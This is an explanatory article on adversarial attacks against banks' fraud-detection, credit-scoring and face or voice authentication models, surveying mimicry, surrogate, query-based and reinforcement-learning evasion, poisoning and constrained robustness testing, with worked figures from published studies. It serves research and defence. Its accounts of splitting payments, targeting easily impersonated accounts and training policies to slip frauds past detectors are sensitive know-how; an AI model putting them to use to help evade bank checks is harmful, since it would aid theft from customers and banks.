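# Adversarial attacks on bank fraud-detection and authentication models, and the defences against them

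## How do banks check payments and customers, and where can an attacker interfere?

Banks use machine-learning models to help decide which payments to stop, which applicants to accept, and whether the person on the phone or in front of the camera is the customer. These models are programs that engineers fit to past cases instead of writing the rules by hand. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a model give a wrong answer. A fraudster might choose an amount for a stolen payment that resembles the victim's ordinary spending, or play a cloned voice to a phone line that checks callers' voices. Researchers call an input made for this purpose an adversarial example.

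*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts worldwide losses from card payment fraud at $33.41 billion for 2024. That figure covers all card fraud, whether or not anyone tried to deceive a model. Much of the research on adversarial examples began with images, and it applies only partly to banking because of what banks check, what data they use, and what happens after a model produces a score.

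### Opening an account and logging in

Suppose a customer, Ana, opens an account on her phone. She photographs her identity document and takes a selfie. One model checks the document for signs of forgery, and another compares the face in the selfie with the face on the document. If Ana also asks for credit, a scoring model estimates how likely she is to default, using what she declares, such as her income, and records that other institutions hold about her.

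Ana can lie about her income, but she cannot edit her file at a credit bureau. Features that an attacker can change are called mutable. Zeng and colleagues treat self-reported fields as mutable and assume that the attacker cannot change credit-bureau records or the bank's internal scores.

Attackers target this first step. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites the identity service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for state workforce agencies in the second half of 2020. The attackers used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. ID.me is not a bank, and the figure includes only attempts it noticed, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

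Once the account exists, the bank has to recognise Ana each time she logs in. It can check her password or registered phone, and a risk model can also score the login by comparing it with her usual ones. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover US federal services and not banks, mention the kind of data such a model can use, including the internet address, location, timing of requests and browser details. If the score is high, the bank can ask for another proof of identity before letting her in.

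### How a face or voice match works

Some banks also check a customer's face or voice. At enrolment, a model turns Ana's selfie or recorded speech into a list of numbers, which the system stores as her template. At login, the model turns a new sample into another list, and the system computes how similar the two lists are. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, s = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|), where **a** is the template and **b** is the new list. The check succeeds if s reaches a threshold.

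Suppose the threshold is 0.60. Ana scores 0.75 on a normal day but 0.56 in bad light, so the system sometimes turns her away. One stranger scores 0.20 and is rejected, but another who looks like her scores 0.62 and gets in. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would let Ana in even in bad light, but it would also let in more strangers. No threshold prevents both errors as long as Ana's scores overlap with strangers' scores.

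The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the check accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it refuses. NIST measures the corresponding rates for individual comparisons and calls them the false match rate and the false non-match rate. Its guidelines require a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. At those limits, a million genuine logins would produce up to 50,000 refusals, and a million attempts by strangers using their own faces would produce about 100 break-ins. The imbalance is deliberate because Ana can try again or use another method if she is refused.

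Researchers often report an equal error rate instead, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. It is useful for comparing systems but a poor guide to how a bank would run one. At that threshold, a voice check with an equal error rate of 2% would accept one stranger in fifty.

These rates don't cover deliberate attacks, because the guidelines call for false matches to be measured with "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own biometrics without imitating the customer. NIST gives this as a reason for allowing biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a registered device, and it rules out voice comparison altogether. A system can meet the 1-in-10,000 limit and still accept a good copy of the customer's face most of the time, because the test doesn't include such copies. Showing a copy to the camera is a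 presentation attack, and feeding it into the software behind the camera is an injection attack.

### From a payment to a decision

Now Ana's account sends €900 to a payee she has never paid. The bank receives a short record of the amount, the time, the payee's account number and country, and the internet address of the connection. These are raw features, because they describe this one payment. On their own they are weak evidence of fraud, since many customers send €900.

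The bank therefore adds aggregated features, which summarise past activity. Suppose Ana made three payments in the previous 24 hours, totalling €150. Her new payment raises the 24-hour count to 4, the sum to €1,050 and the mean to €262.50, and switches on a "new payee" marker. Similar figures over an hour, a week and a month capture habits on other timescales. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) uses several such feature sets for two datasets from a large banking group. In one feature set, the amount was the only raw feature, alongside 26 aggregated ones.

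A model takes all these features and returns a risk score, a number indicating how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. According to Zeng and colleagues, gradient-boosted decision trees are still a common choice in production. They add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Banks run hand-written rules alongside the model. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, part of an online textbook by researchers in Brussels, gives two invented examples. One rule denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. Another assigns a score of 0.95 if the card's previous payment was made on a different continent less than an hour earlier. Investigators can write a new rule as soon as they notice a new trick, but changing the model requires retraining it. However, a rule only catches tricks that someone has already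 noticed, usually ones that show up in a few features, while the model can pick up combinations of features that no investigator would think to write down.

The bank then uses the score and the rules to decide what to do with the payment. It approves the payment if the score is low. If the score is somewhat higher, it may challenge the customer, for instance by asking her to confirm the payment in the app. Above that, it can block the payment or hold it for an analyst to review.

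The order of these steps has changed, at least in some places. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) described a system modelled on their industrial partner's. It ran simple checks and blocking rules before authorisation, and used aggregated features and the model only afterwards, so a high score could stop the next fraud on a card but not the one that had triggered it.

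*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 7 billion parameters that Ant International, a payment company rather than a bank, put into use in June 2026. Each card payment starts a scoring request. One system collects the payment's features and the recent histories of the user, the card and the device. Collecting the histories alone takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. The same system looks up a summary of the user's links to other users, which the company computes in advance. The model then returns a score, and a separate system combines it with the active rules and a limit on how many payments it may stop. The whole process must finish within 250 milliseconds, so the score arrives in time to affect the payment.

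Banks are moving in the same direction. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the app-based bank Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customer records, including payments, transfers and navigation inside the app. The model was then adapted to six tasks, including credit scoring and fraud detection. In offline fraud tests, the largest version raised recall (the share of frauds caught) by 64.7% relative to Revolut's specialised model. The paper gives no absolute figures, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 33% or from 50% to 82%. Sharing one model across several decisions saves work, but a single blind spot could affect all of them.

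### Rare frauds and limited staff

The score at which a bank reviews a payment depends a good deal on how many alerts its staff can handle. At the Royal Bank of Canada, according to *ChequeMark* (2026), reviewing one alert about a suspicious cheque can take up to twenty minutes. Carminati and colleagues assumed that a bank can inspect about 1% of its monthly transactions, and Ant International limits its interventions to 0.5% of payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues define a day's alerts as the *k* payments with the highest scores, where *k* is the number that investigators can handle. This is a simplification, because real systems raise alerts as payments arrive, but it shows that a fraudulent payment only has to score below the cut-off to avoid review, and that the cut-off depends partly on everyone else's payments.

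Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.2% (2,000) are fraudulent, and its analysts can review 1% (10,000). If the model flags 10,000 payments and 1,600 of them are fraudulent, its recall is 1,600 / 2,000 = 80%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are fraudulent, is 1,600 / 10,000 = 16%.

Then an attack hides 800 frauds, half of those the bank was catching. Analysts still review 10,000 payments, but 800 genuine payments replace the hidden frauds.

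| | Approve everything | Model, no attack | Model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 0 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 0 | 8,400 | 9,200 |
| Recall | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Precision | undefined | 16% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 99.80% | 99.12% | 98.96% |

Recall and precision both halve. If the bank had kept a fixed score threshold instead of refilling the queue, it would have had 9,200 alerts and slightly higher precision, at 8.7%. Accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points, which is easy to overlook on a dashboard. The highest accuracy in the table comes from approving everything, which catches no fraud.

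Carminati and colleagues tested Banksealer, a detector that their partner bank was using, on the bank's own records with synthetic frauds added. Its accuracy was 98.4%, but it caught only 11.5% of the frauds (its recall), and only 8.5% of the transactions it flagged were fraudulent (its precision). The comparison with their other models is a little unfair to Banksealer, because they tuned those models and left Banksealer with the settings the bank's analysts had chosen. The result still shows that a detector can have high accuracy while missing most frauds.

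Researchers therefore prefer PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, one lowers the threshold step by step and plots precision against recall at each step. A common way to calculate the area is average precision, AP = Σ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) Pⱼ, where Rⱼ and Pⱼ are recall and precision after step *j*. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the share of frauds in the data, here 0.002, so a useless model gets a low score.

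A more familiar measure is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of genuine payments that the model flags. With 998,000 genuine payments, flagging 1% of them would take up nearly all of the review team's capacity. The thresholds the bank could use therefore all fall in the first hundredth of the graph, and the attack in the table moves the flagged share only from 0.84% to 0.92%. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Summary* of performance measures likewise finds the ROC area poorly suited to rare fraud. It recommends also looking at average precision and at precision among the alerts that investigators can check.

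These measures don't show whether the test data resemble a bank's traffic. For eight weeks in the summer of 2026, Ant International had its new model and two existing ones score live payments without intervening. Han and colleagues report that the new model caught 29.79% of risky transactions in the top 0.5% of scores, while the older tree model caught 7.39%. On a synthetic card dataset from IBM, the new model caught 83.22% of frauds in the same share of top scores. The two datasets differ in many ways, but a gap this large is a good reason not to treat any benchmark result as the performance of a working system. Even the better model missed most of the risky live transactions at this threshold, quite possibly without anyone using an adversarial technique.

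### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

NIST sorts attackers by what they want, what they know and what they can do. An attacker may want to disrupt a service, get a wrong answer from a model, or extract private information. In a bank, disruption could mean setting off so many false alarms that genuine customers can't pay. Extraction could mean learning how the fraud model works. The typical fraudster wants the model to wrongly classify a fraudulent payment as genuine.

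On knowledge, the usual labels are white-box, grey-box and black-box. Carminati and colleagues spell out what these mean for a bank:

- A white-box attacker has everything, including the training data, the features, the algorithm and its fitted parameters. Their example is an intern at the bank.
- A grey-box attacker knows how the bank computes its features and has a month of the victim's transactions, but has neither the model nor its training data.
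- A black-box attacker knows nothing about the detector. This attacker has a month of the victim's transactions, plus some other set of bank records, perhaps an old leak or data from another institution.

Few criminals will have white-box access, but researchers test this case because it is the worst one. Black-box attackers are more realistic. They can use other bank records to train a surrogate model, which imitates the bank's detector, and test payments on it before sending them. A mimicry attack is simpler and copies the statistical pattern of genuine customers.

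Two families of attack differ in what the attacker must be able to do. In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts inputs for a trained model to score, which requires only the ability to submit a payment, an application or a voice sample. A poisoning attack corrupts the data the bank uses to train or retrain the model, so that the model later gives wrong answers.

An attacker may not need to break in to poison a bank's training data, because banks train their models on their own traffic. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that investigators label only a small number of payments. Customers dispute some others, and the rest count as genuine after a certain time, such as a month. Unnoticed fraud can therefore enter the training data labelled as genuine. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, nevertheless consider poisoning very hard in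 this field, because a few criminals can add only a tiny fraction of daily transactions. They acknowledge that retraining on the most recent data could make it easier, since this gives new payments more weight.

### How fraud differs from image recognition

An attacker can adjust much less in a payment than in the standard image experiment, where they can change every pixel a little. According to Carminati and colleagues, the attacker fully controls only two features of a payment, the amount and the time. The payee has to be an account from which the attacker can collect the money, and the attacker can't change the victim's past payments.

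The aggregated features are also difficult for an attacker because they depend on each other. Suppose an attack algorithm, working directly on the model's inputs, finds that the payment would pass with a count of 3, a sum of €200 and a mean of €90 over the same 24 hours. Three payments that average €90 add up to €270, so no real payment can produce this combination. Lunghi and colleagues add that the attacker cannot see some features, such as the recent number of frauds at a particular shop terminal.

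Each attempt also uses up some of the attacker's resources. NIST notes that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, which it considers relatively few. That may well be true for an online image service, but each query to a bank's model is a payment from a stolen card or a compromised account, and the bank may block it at any point.

An attacker learns less than one might expect even from an approved payment, because an investigator may review it later and block the card, and the model may have been retrained in the meantime. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that the size of the threat depends on how many cards an attacker can afford, but they don't specify the number. The attacker does, however, learn of a refusal immediately. Han and colleagues show one case from Ant International's data in which somebody switched cards after a refusal, switched both card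 and device after a second, and succeeded on the third attempt, two minutes after the first. As an attack on a model this is unsophisticated, but it suggests that some criminals are willing to lose a few cards to get a payment approved.

Attackers can alter payments more freely than images. An altered image normally has to look unchanged to a person, but in the worked example above, analysts never see 990,000 of the million payments. A thief who takes €90 instead of €900 has made an enormous change by the standards of image research, yet nobody has an original payment to compare it with. The remaining human check is mostly the customer reading her statement, perhaps weeks later.

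Attacks on face and voice checks are more like the image experiments than attacks on payment checks are. A picture or recording consists of thousands of values that an attacker can adjust almost continuously, and few of the bookkeeping constraints on payments apply. NIST cites a physical example in which printed eyeglass frames made face-recognition systems misidentify the wearer as someone else.

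## How can a fraudster get a payment past the model?

A fraudster who has taken over a customer's account controls little more than the amount and time of each payment, so they have to find amounts and times that the model scores below the bank's cut-off. In a mimicry attack, they work these out from the records of genuine customers. In a surrogate attack, they first test payments on an imitation of the bank's model. In a query attack, they attempt one payment after another and learn from the bank's responses. Reinforcement learning turns those responses into a general policy for choosing the next payment.

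### Copying genuine customers

Mimicry takes the least preparation, because the fraudster needs only some genuine payments to copy. The payments don't need fraud labels, since almost every payment in a random sample is genuine.

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, tested a simple way of imitating genuine payments as a baseline for their own attack. They fitted a statistical distribution to 1,000 genuine payments, drew new payments from it, and sent these to a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. Using the whole training set instead of 1,000 payments hardly changed the results. On simulated card data, the forest accepted up to 86% of the payments when the attacker could set every feature. In real fraud, the attacker can't set the aggregated features, which summarise a customer's payments over time. For example, an €80 payment on a Tuesday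 afternoon may be typical of Ana, but not if it is her ninth that day. When the attacker couldn't set these features, the forest accepted at most 26% of the imitation payments, compared with 18% of ordinary simulated frauds.

An attacker who has Ana's purchase history can imitate her spending in particular. Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023), in *FRAUDability*, tested this on purchases from an e-commerce platform, not a bank. Their data had no fraud labels, so they inserted artificial frauds into customers' histories. The share of frauds that escaped detection rose from 24% when they chose the amount, time and product type at random to 36% when they used a forecast of the customer's next purchase amount. The amount stolen per account rose much less, from €215 to €245, presumably because purchases that match ordinary spending are usually small.

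A thief who wants more can split a large transaction into several small ones, each below the level at which the detector reacts, as *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes. Aggregated features make this harder. If the thief splits the €900 payment from Ana's account into nine payments of €100, the 24-hour sum is still €1,050, and the count rises from 4 to 12.

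### Some customers are easier to impersonate

To find the accounts a thief would do best to attack, Doytshman and colleagues also trained a model to estimate, from a customer's past purchases, how much a thief could take without being noticed. They then attacked the 100 accounts with the highest estimates. With random frauds, the undetected share rose from 24% to 38%, and the money stolen per account from €215 to €574.

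Estimates tended to be high for customers with large average purchases, long gaps between purchases, and widely varying amounts. This makes sense because few amounts look out of place when a customer's purchases range from €5 to €2,000.

The choice of account mattered less when the researchers had refined the frauds on a surrogate model. Those frauds escaped detection 93% of the time on randomly chosen accounts and 99% on the selected ones.

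These figures come from quite a narrow test. To have enough history, Doytshman and colleagues kept only customers with at least 30 transactions, about 1% of the total. The target was an anomaly detector trained without labelled fraud, and the attacker's data came from the same platform as the defender's. Still, a bank could calculate the same estimates for its own customers and ask for extra proof of identity where the estimates are high.

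### Testing payments on an imitation of the bank's model

Carminati and colleagues carried out the founding study on bank data. Their two datasets held about 549,000 payments from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. The records contained only genuine payments, so they worked with the bank's experts to add synthetic frauds, modelled on phishing and on malware that hijacks transfers. They trained the detectors on payments from October 2014 to January 2015 and attacked them in February. A detector could flag the 1% of payments with the highest scores.

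They tested six detectors. Four were standard models: a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost (a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees) and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The fifth, an active-learning system, combined an anomaly detector with a random forest trained on analysts' feedback. The sixth was Banksealer, the bank's own system.

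The black-box attacker trained a surrogate on the 2012–13 data, using different features from the bank's. Before each planned payment, the attacker ran candidate payments through the surrogate and sent only those it classified as genuine. The attacker also needs the victim's recent transactions and access to the account.

The attacker planned 20 payments of €2,500 from each of 80 accounts in the first scenario, 10 payments of €10,000 from each of 160 accounts in the second, and 5 payments of €15,000 from each of 320 accounts in the third. The table gives the range of results across the three scenarios. The evasion rate is the share of sent payments that the bank's detector accepted, averaged over victims. For comparison, the second column shows how many ordinary synthetic frauds each detector missed in validation.

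| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Black-box evasion rate | Victims for whom the bank noticed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

An evasion rate means little unless it is compared with the share of ordinary frauds that the detector misses. Banksealer accepted 75–95% of the attacker's payments, but it also missed 89% of ordinary frauds, so the surrogate may have added nothing. The attack had a much larger effect on the random forest, which missed 4% of ordinary frauds but accepted about 60% of the attacker's payments. The comparison is rough because the ordinary frauds had a different mix of amounts and timings.

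The bank's random forest was among the hardest models to deceive with payments the surrogate had approved, even though the surrogate was also a random forest. Logistic regression, which was already a weak detector, was the easiest. At least in this experiment, the quality of the bank's detector mattered more than its similarity to the surrogate.

Extra knowledge helped attackers surprisingly little. An attacker who had the bank's actual training data but didn't know its features got 57–59% of payments past the random forest, slightly less than the attacker with old data. A grey-box attacker, who knew the features but had only the old data, got 52–65% past it. Against the active-learning system, grey-box knowledge raised the attacker's success rate by 6 to 10 percentage points.

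### What the attack would cost a bank

In the first scenario, the attacker planned 1,600 payments of €2,500, worth €4 million in total. The surrogate approved 58.5% of them, so the attacker sent 936 payments worth €2.34 million. The logistic regression model accepted practically all of these, which is consistent with the reported loss of €2,329,885.

The same calculation does not reproduce the reported loss for the random forest. Its 63% evasion rate would mean 590 accepted payments and a loss of €1.47 million, but the reported loss is €650,507, equivalent to 260 payments, or 28% of those sent.

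Part of the explanation lies in the definitions. If the attacker sends Xₙ payments from victim *n*'s account and the bank accepts Yₙ of them, then for N victims and payments of K euros:

evasion rate = (1/N) Σ Yₙ/Xₙ

money stolen = K Σ Yₙ

The evasion rate gives every victim the same weight, however many payments the attacker sent from their account. Suppose the attacker sends 2 payments from Ana's account and the bank accepts both, then sends 18 from Ben's account and the bank accepts 4. The evasion rate is the average of 100% and 22%, which is 61%, but the bank has accepted only 6 of the 20 payments, or 30%. The reported loss suggests that the random forest also tended to accept a smaller share of payments from accounts where the attacker sent many.

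Averaging can't explain the whole gap. If *a* is the share of a victim's planned payments that the attacker sends, and *r* is the share of those that the bank accepts, then the accepted share of planned payments is a × r. This is at least a + r − 1, because (1 − a)(1 − r) can't be negative. Averaged over all victims, it is at least 58.5% + 63% − 100% = 21.5%, or 344 payments worth €860,000. The reported loss is lower, so either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers counted the money in a way that their formulas don't show. They may have stopped counting once the bank noticed an attack, but the paper doesn't mention this. Either way, a bank shouldn't read the 63% as the share of money it would lose.

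Carminati and colleagues conclude that the third scenario was generally the best strategy for a black-box attacker. They write that all three scenarios had the same target total, but the amounts in their table add up to €4 million, €16 million and €24 million. Losses with the random forest were 16%, 17% and 34% of these targets, so the third scenario was still the most successful. One likely reason is that the attacker sent only three or four payments per victim instead of about twelve, which gave the bank fewer chances to notice.

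The white-box attacker's surrogate is an exact copy of the bank's detector. The researchers tuned this attack to send only payments sure to pass, which gave it an evasion rate of 100% against all six detectors. In the first scenario, the attacker sent 39.3% of the planned payments to the random forest instead of 58.5%, and all of them went through, for a loss of €1.58 million.

A fraudster who evades detection perfectly doesn't necessarily steal the most money. In the third scenario, the white-box attacker took €7.70 million from the bank with the random forest, while the black-box attacker, who sent more than twice as many payments, took €8.08 million. Against Banksealer, the white-box attacker took €5.28 million and the black-box attacker took €11.67 million.

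Carminati and colleagues doubt that criminals could easily carry out the attack, because banks guard their data closely. The attack on the random forest was also risky, because even in the third scenario the bank noticed something in 68% of attacked accounts. Both datasets came from one bank, so the results don't show whether records leaked from a different bank would work as well.

### How well do tricks transfer between models?

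A surrogate attack only works if a payment that deceives the surrogate also deceives the bank's model. Researchers call this transfer. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, found a very high rate of it. They trained logistic regression on a public set of 284,807 European card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They then altered each fraud that the model had caught, using a standard formula:

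x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the list of features, J measures the model's error, and ∇J is the rate at which the error changes with each feature. The formula moves every feature by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. Recall fell from 92% to 56%. Fok and colleagues then gave 36 altered frauds to a random forest, which misclassified 34 (94%).

Applying that 94% to a bank would be a mistake. Both models learned from the same dataset, which an outside attacker would rarely have. The data's publisher had also replaced nearly all the original features with 28 anonymised components, each a mixture of many features, to protect customers. In the example Fok and colleagues give, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time moved by about two seconds, while each of the 28 components shifted by 2.2. A customer can't enter these components in a payment form, and it isn't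 clear that any real payment would produce those values.

Carminati and colleagues ran a similar test in an appendix and got a very different result. They altered frauds to deceive a neural network, then gave them to a random forest trained on the same bank data with the same features. For this they had to assume an insider who could write altered aggregated features straight into the bank's system. Two of the three methods deceived the neural network at least 98% of the time, but the random forest only 16% of the time. The third deceived the network 12% of the time and the forest 9%. The two studies used different data and different sizes of change, so they don't establish which rate is typical, but they show that success against a surrogate can be a poor guide to success against the bank's model.

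### Learning from the bank's answers

A fraudster without bank records can still try payments and see the results. In image research, a typical query attack starts from an input the model gets wrong. The attacker then moves it gradually towards the intended input, checking the model's answer at each step.

This is hard to do with payments, because the largest amount the model will accept changes during the search. Suppose that €90 from Ana's account would pass and €900 would fail. If the limit stayed fixed, the fraudster could locate it to within €10 in seven attempts, by trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time. But each payment that goes through changes the count and the sum for the last 24 hours, which moves the limit. Lunghi and colleagues add that these methods need roughly the same number of queries for every new payment, because nothing learned from one card carries over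 to the next.

An early study shows how much an attack's success can depend on the test conditions. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony adapted three query methods from image recognition. Using a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, they tried to get 82 correctly rejected applications accepted. Every attempt failed at first because the software treated a risk score below 0.5 as an acceptance, while the model rejected anything above 0.192. Once the researchers set the right threshold, all three methods succeeded every time.

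In one example, the application had a risk score of 0.275. The original software would have counted that as a success and stopped. The corrected version changed a single field, the status of the applicant's checking account, and the score fell to 0.127. Whether a real applicant could do this depends on which bank holds the account, since a bank can check its own records.

The 0% came from a wrong setting and the 100% from unlimited access to a small model, so neither is a good estimate for a live system. Cartella and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They used a surrogate to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted them to a production system, which they don't name for confidentiality reasons. The system gave 35 of them (80%) a lower risk score than the original and accepted 6 (13.6%) without human review. With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere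 from 6% to 27%. The result is still valuable because the other experiments described here used detectors that researchers had set up themselves.

Banks can make query attacks harder. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* proposes choosing randomly among classifiers so that an attacker needs more queries, but tests this only on synthetic data. Researchers don't risk losing cards as fraudsters do, but query attacks can still be impractical for them. Zeng and colleagues ran one of theirs on only part of their benchmark because it took too much computing time.

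Criminals also seem to react to refusals, though less systematically. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) models fraud sequences from Ant International on the premise that the outcome of each attempt influences the amount, waiting time, card and device used for the next.

### Training a program to choose payments

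Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by rewarding the choices that work. Lunghi and colleagues used it to design an attack, FRAUD-RLA, that needs neither bank records nor a customer's history. They divide the features of a payment into three groups:

- Controllable features are those the attacker chooses, such as the amount.
- Known features are visible to the attacker but fixed, such as details of the stolen card.
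- Unknown features are hidden from the attacker, such as the card's recent payments.

In each round, the program receives the known features of a card and picks values for the controllable ones. The detector then evaluates the complete payment, including the unknown features. The reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if it doesn't. At first the program picks values almost at random, but it gradually shifts towards those that have earned rewards. It also learns which values go together, since an amount that is normal in a luxury shop may be unusual in a café.

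The fraudster aims to get as many payments as possible accepted over the whole series, not to find one perfect payment at the end. The program therefore has to balance trying new values, which uses up cards, against repeating values that have worked. What it learns from one card helps with the next, which is the main advantage over a query attack.

The researchers tested the attack on a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a simple rule that rejected payments with extreme values. The table shows the share of payments accepted over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts, next to the best mimicry result. The simulated data keep the meaning of each feature. The public data are the anonymised European card payments again, and for these the researchers chose at random which components the attacker could control.

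| Data and detector | What the attacker controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | All features | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, random forest | No aggregated features | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | All features | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, neural network | No aggregated features | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
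| Public, random forest | All features | 87% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| Public, random forest | A quarter of features | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Public, neural network | All features | 87% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| Public, neural network | A quarter of features | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

Each figure is an average over all attempts so far, so it includes the early failures. In the top row, the detector accepted 45 of the first 300 payments (15%), 370 of the first 1,000 (37%) and 3,000 of the first 4,000 (75%). It therefore accepted 2,630 of the 3,000 payments between attempts 1,001 and 4,000, or 88%. The program had become very good at getting payments accepted by then, but it had failed 630 times in its first 1,000 attempts.

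Mimicry did better than FRAUD-RLA when the attacker controlled every feature, which no real fraudster does. FRAUD-RLA did much better in most of the tests where the attacker had less control. The tests on simulated data without control over aggregated features are probably the closest to real fraud. In those tests, the neural network accepted 97% of FRAUD-RLA's payments and the random forest only 28%, although both had caught about the same share of ordinary frauds (81% and 82%). Against the random forest, FRAUD-RLA did barely better than mimicry, even after thousands of attempts.

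The random forest did worse on the public data, accepting 64% even though the attacker controlled only a quarter of the features. But those features were again anonymised components that no fraudster can set directly, so I give this result less weight.

The attack also needs many cards, because in this model of fraud a refusal can block the card as well as the payment. An attacker without access to the aggregated features would get about 1,120 payments accepted and 2,880 refused over 4,000 attempts against the random forest. Against the neural network, the first 300 attempts would bring 240 accepted payments and 60 refusals, which a well-supplied criminal group might tolerate.

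Lunghi and colleagues also balanced their datasets, so that half of the payments were fraudulent. They argue that this doesn't directly affect their attack, but it does affect the detector. On the simulated data, the random forest had a recall of 82% and a precision of 95%, so for every 100 frauds and 100 genuine payments, it caught 82 of the frauds and wrongly flagged about 4 of the genuine payments. If it wrongly flagged the same share of genuine payments at the bank in the earlier example, where 0.2% of a million payments are fraudulent, it would raise about 43,000 false alarms, and the bank's analysts can review only 10,000 payments.

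Such a bank would have to flag fewer payments, so more frauds would pass even without an attack. But it could also train its model on far more genuine payments than a balanced dataset contains, which might make the model harder to deceive. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger without a test at realistic fraud rates.

The simulation also makes the attack easier in other ways. It treats each payment as a separate event, so even a thousand frauds don't change the aggregated features of later payments. The detector also stays the same for all 4,000 attempts. If a bank retrained its model in that time, the program would have to learn again with new cards.

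Finally, the program learns at once whether each payment succeeded. If an investigator later reversed an approval, the program would already have been rewarded for a payment that earned nothing, and would keep making similar ones. Lunghi and colleagues list delayed feedback and features that take categories instead of numbers as subjects for future work. They also point out that limits on how often a fraudster can pay without raising an alarm would hinder the attack, which they don't consider an immediate threat to any real system.

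## How should robustness be measured when a financial record must stay valid?

Researchers measure a model's robustness by attacking it and counting how often it still gives the right answer. They usually limit how much the attack may change each input. This works for images, because an image remains valid when every pixel changes slightly. An equally small change can make a loan application invalid, and the lender's software may then reject it before any model scores it. A financial model's measured robustness therefore depends on whether the attack had to produce feasible records, meaning records that follow the same rules as real ones.

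### How a small change makes a record impossible

Suppose Ana borrows €10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. Her monthly instalment follows from those three figures:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

Here L is the loan, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. Since 1.01³⁶ is about 1.4308, the instalment is about €332.14. If an attack cuts the loan to €9,000, the instalment has to fall to €298.93. An attack that treats the instalment as a separate feature may leave it at €332.14 or even raise it, depending on what lowers the risk score, and so produce a loan that no lender could have issued.

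Categories cause a similar problem. A model typically represents the card type as several columns, with a 1 for the true type and 0 for the others, so a Visa card might be (1, 0, 0) and a Mastercard (0, 1, 0). An attack that can move each column by 0.5 may turn the Visa card into (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is invalid because a card can't be half Visa and half Mastercard.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the rules for such records into four types. Some features are immutable for the attacker. Others must stay within bounds, take a certain type of value (such as a whole number or a category), or agree with other features, as the instalment must. The permitted changes δ to a record x are then:

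Δ(x) = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ obeys every rule}

The first condition is the usual limit on the size of the change, ‖δ‖, which must stay within the budget ε. Size can mean the largest change in any one feature or the overall distance between the old and new records. Image research mostly leaves out the second condition.

Much of the evidence comes from the public loan records of Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with individual lenders. In these records, Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 features as immutable because the company controls them, and they identify ten relationships between features.

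### Attacks that obey the rules

An attack can account for the rules by subtracting a penalty for each broken rule from the quantity it is designed to increase. An instalment that is wrong by €33 gets a larger penalty than one that is wrong by €3. CPGD, an early attack of this kind, barely worked. On the Lending Club data, it did not lower the accuracy of any of the five neural networks that Simonetto and colleagues tested.

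Their own attack, CAPGD, also repairs the record after every step by recalculating each feature that a formula determines. It takes smaller steps when progress stalls, and it starts both from the original record and from a random one nearby. Repair mattered only on the Lending Club data, where one of the networks still detected 38.3% of bad loans under attack without repair, compared with 27.1% with it. Repair made practically no difference on data about phishing addresses and intensive-care patients, probably because few of the rules there fix a feature's exact value.

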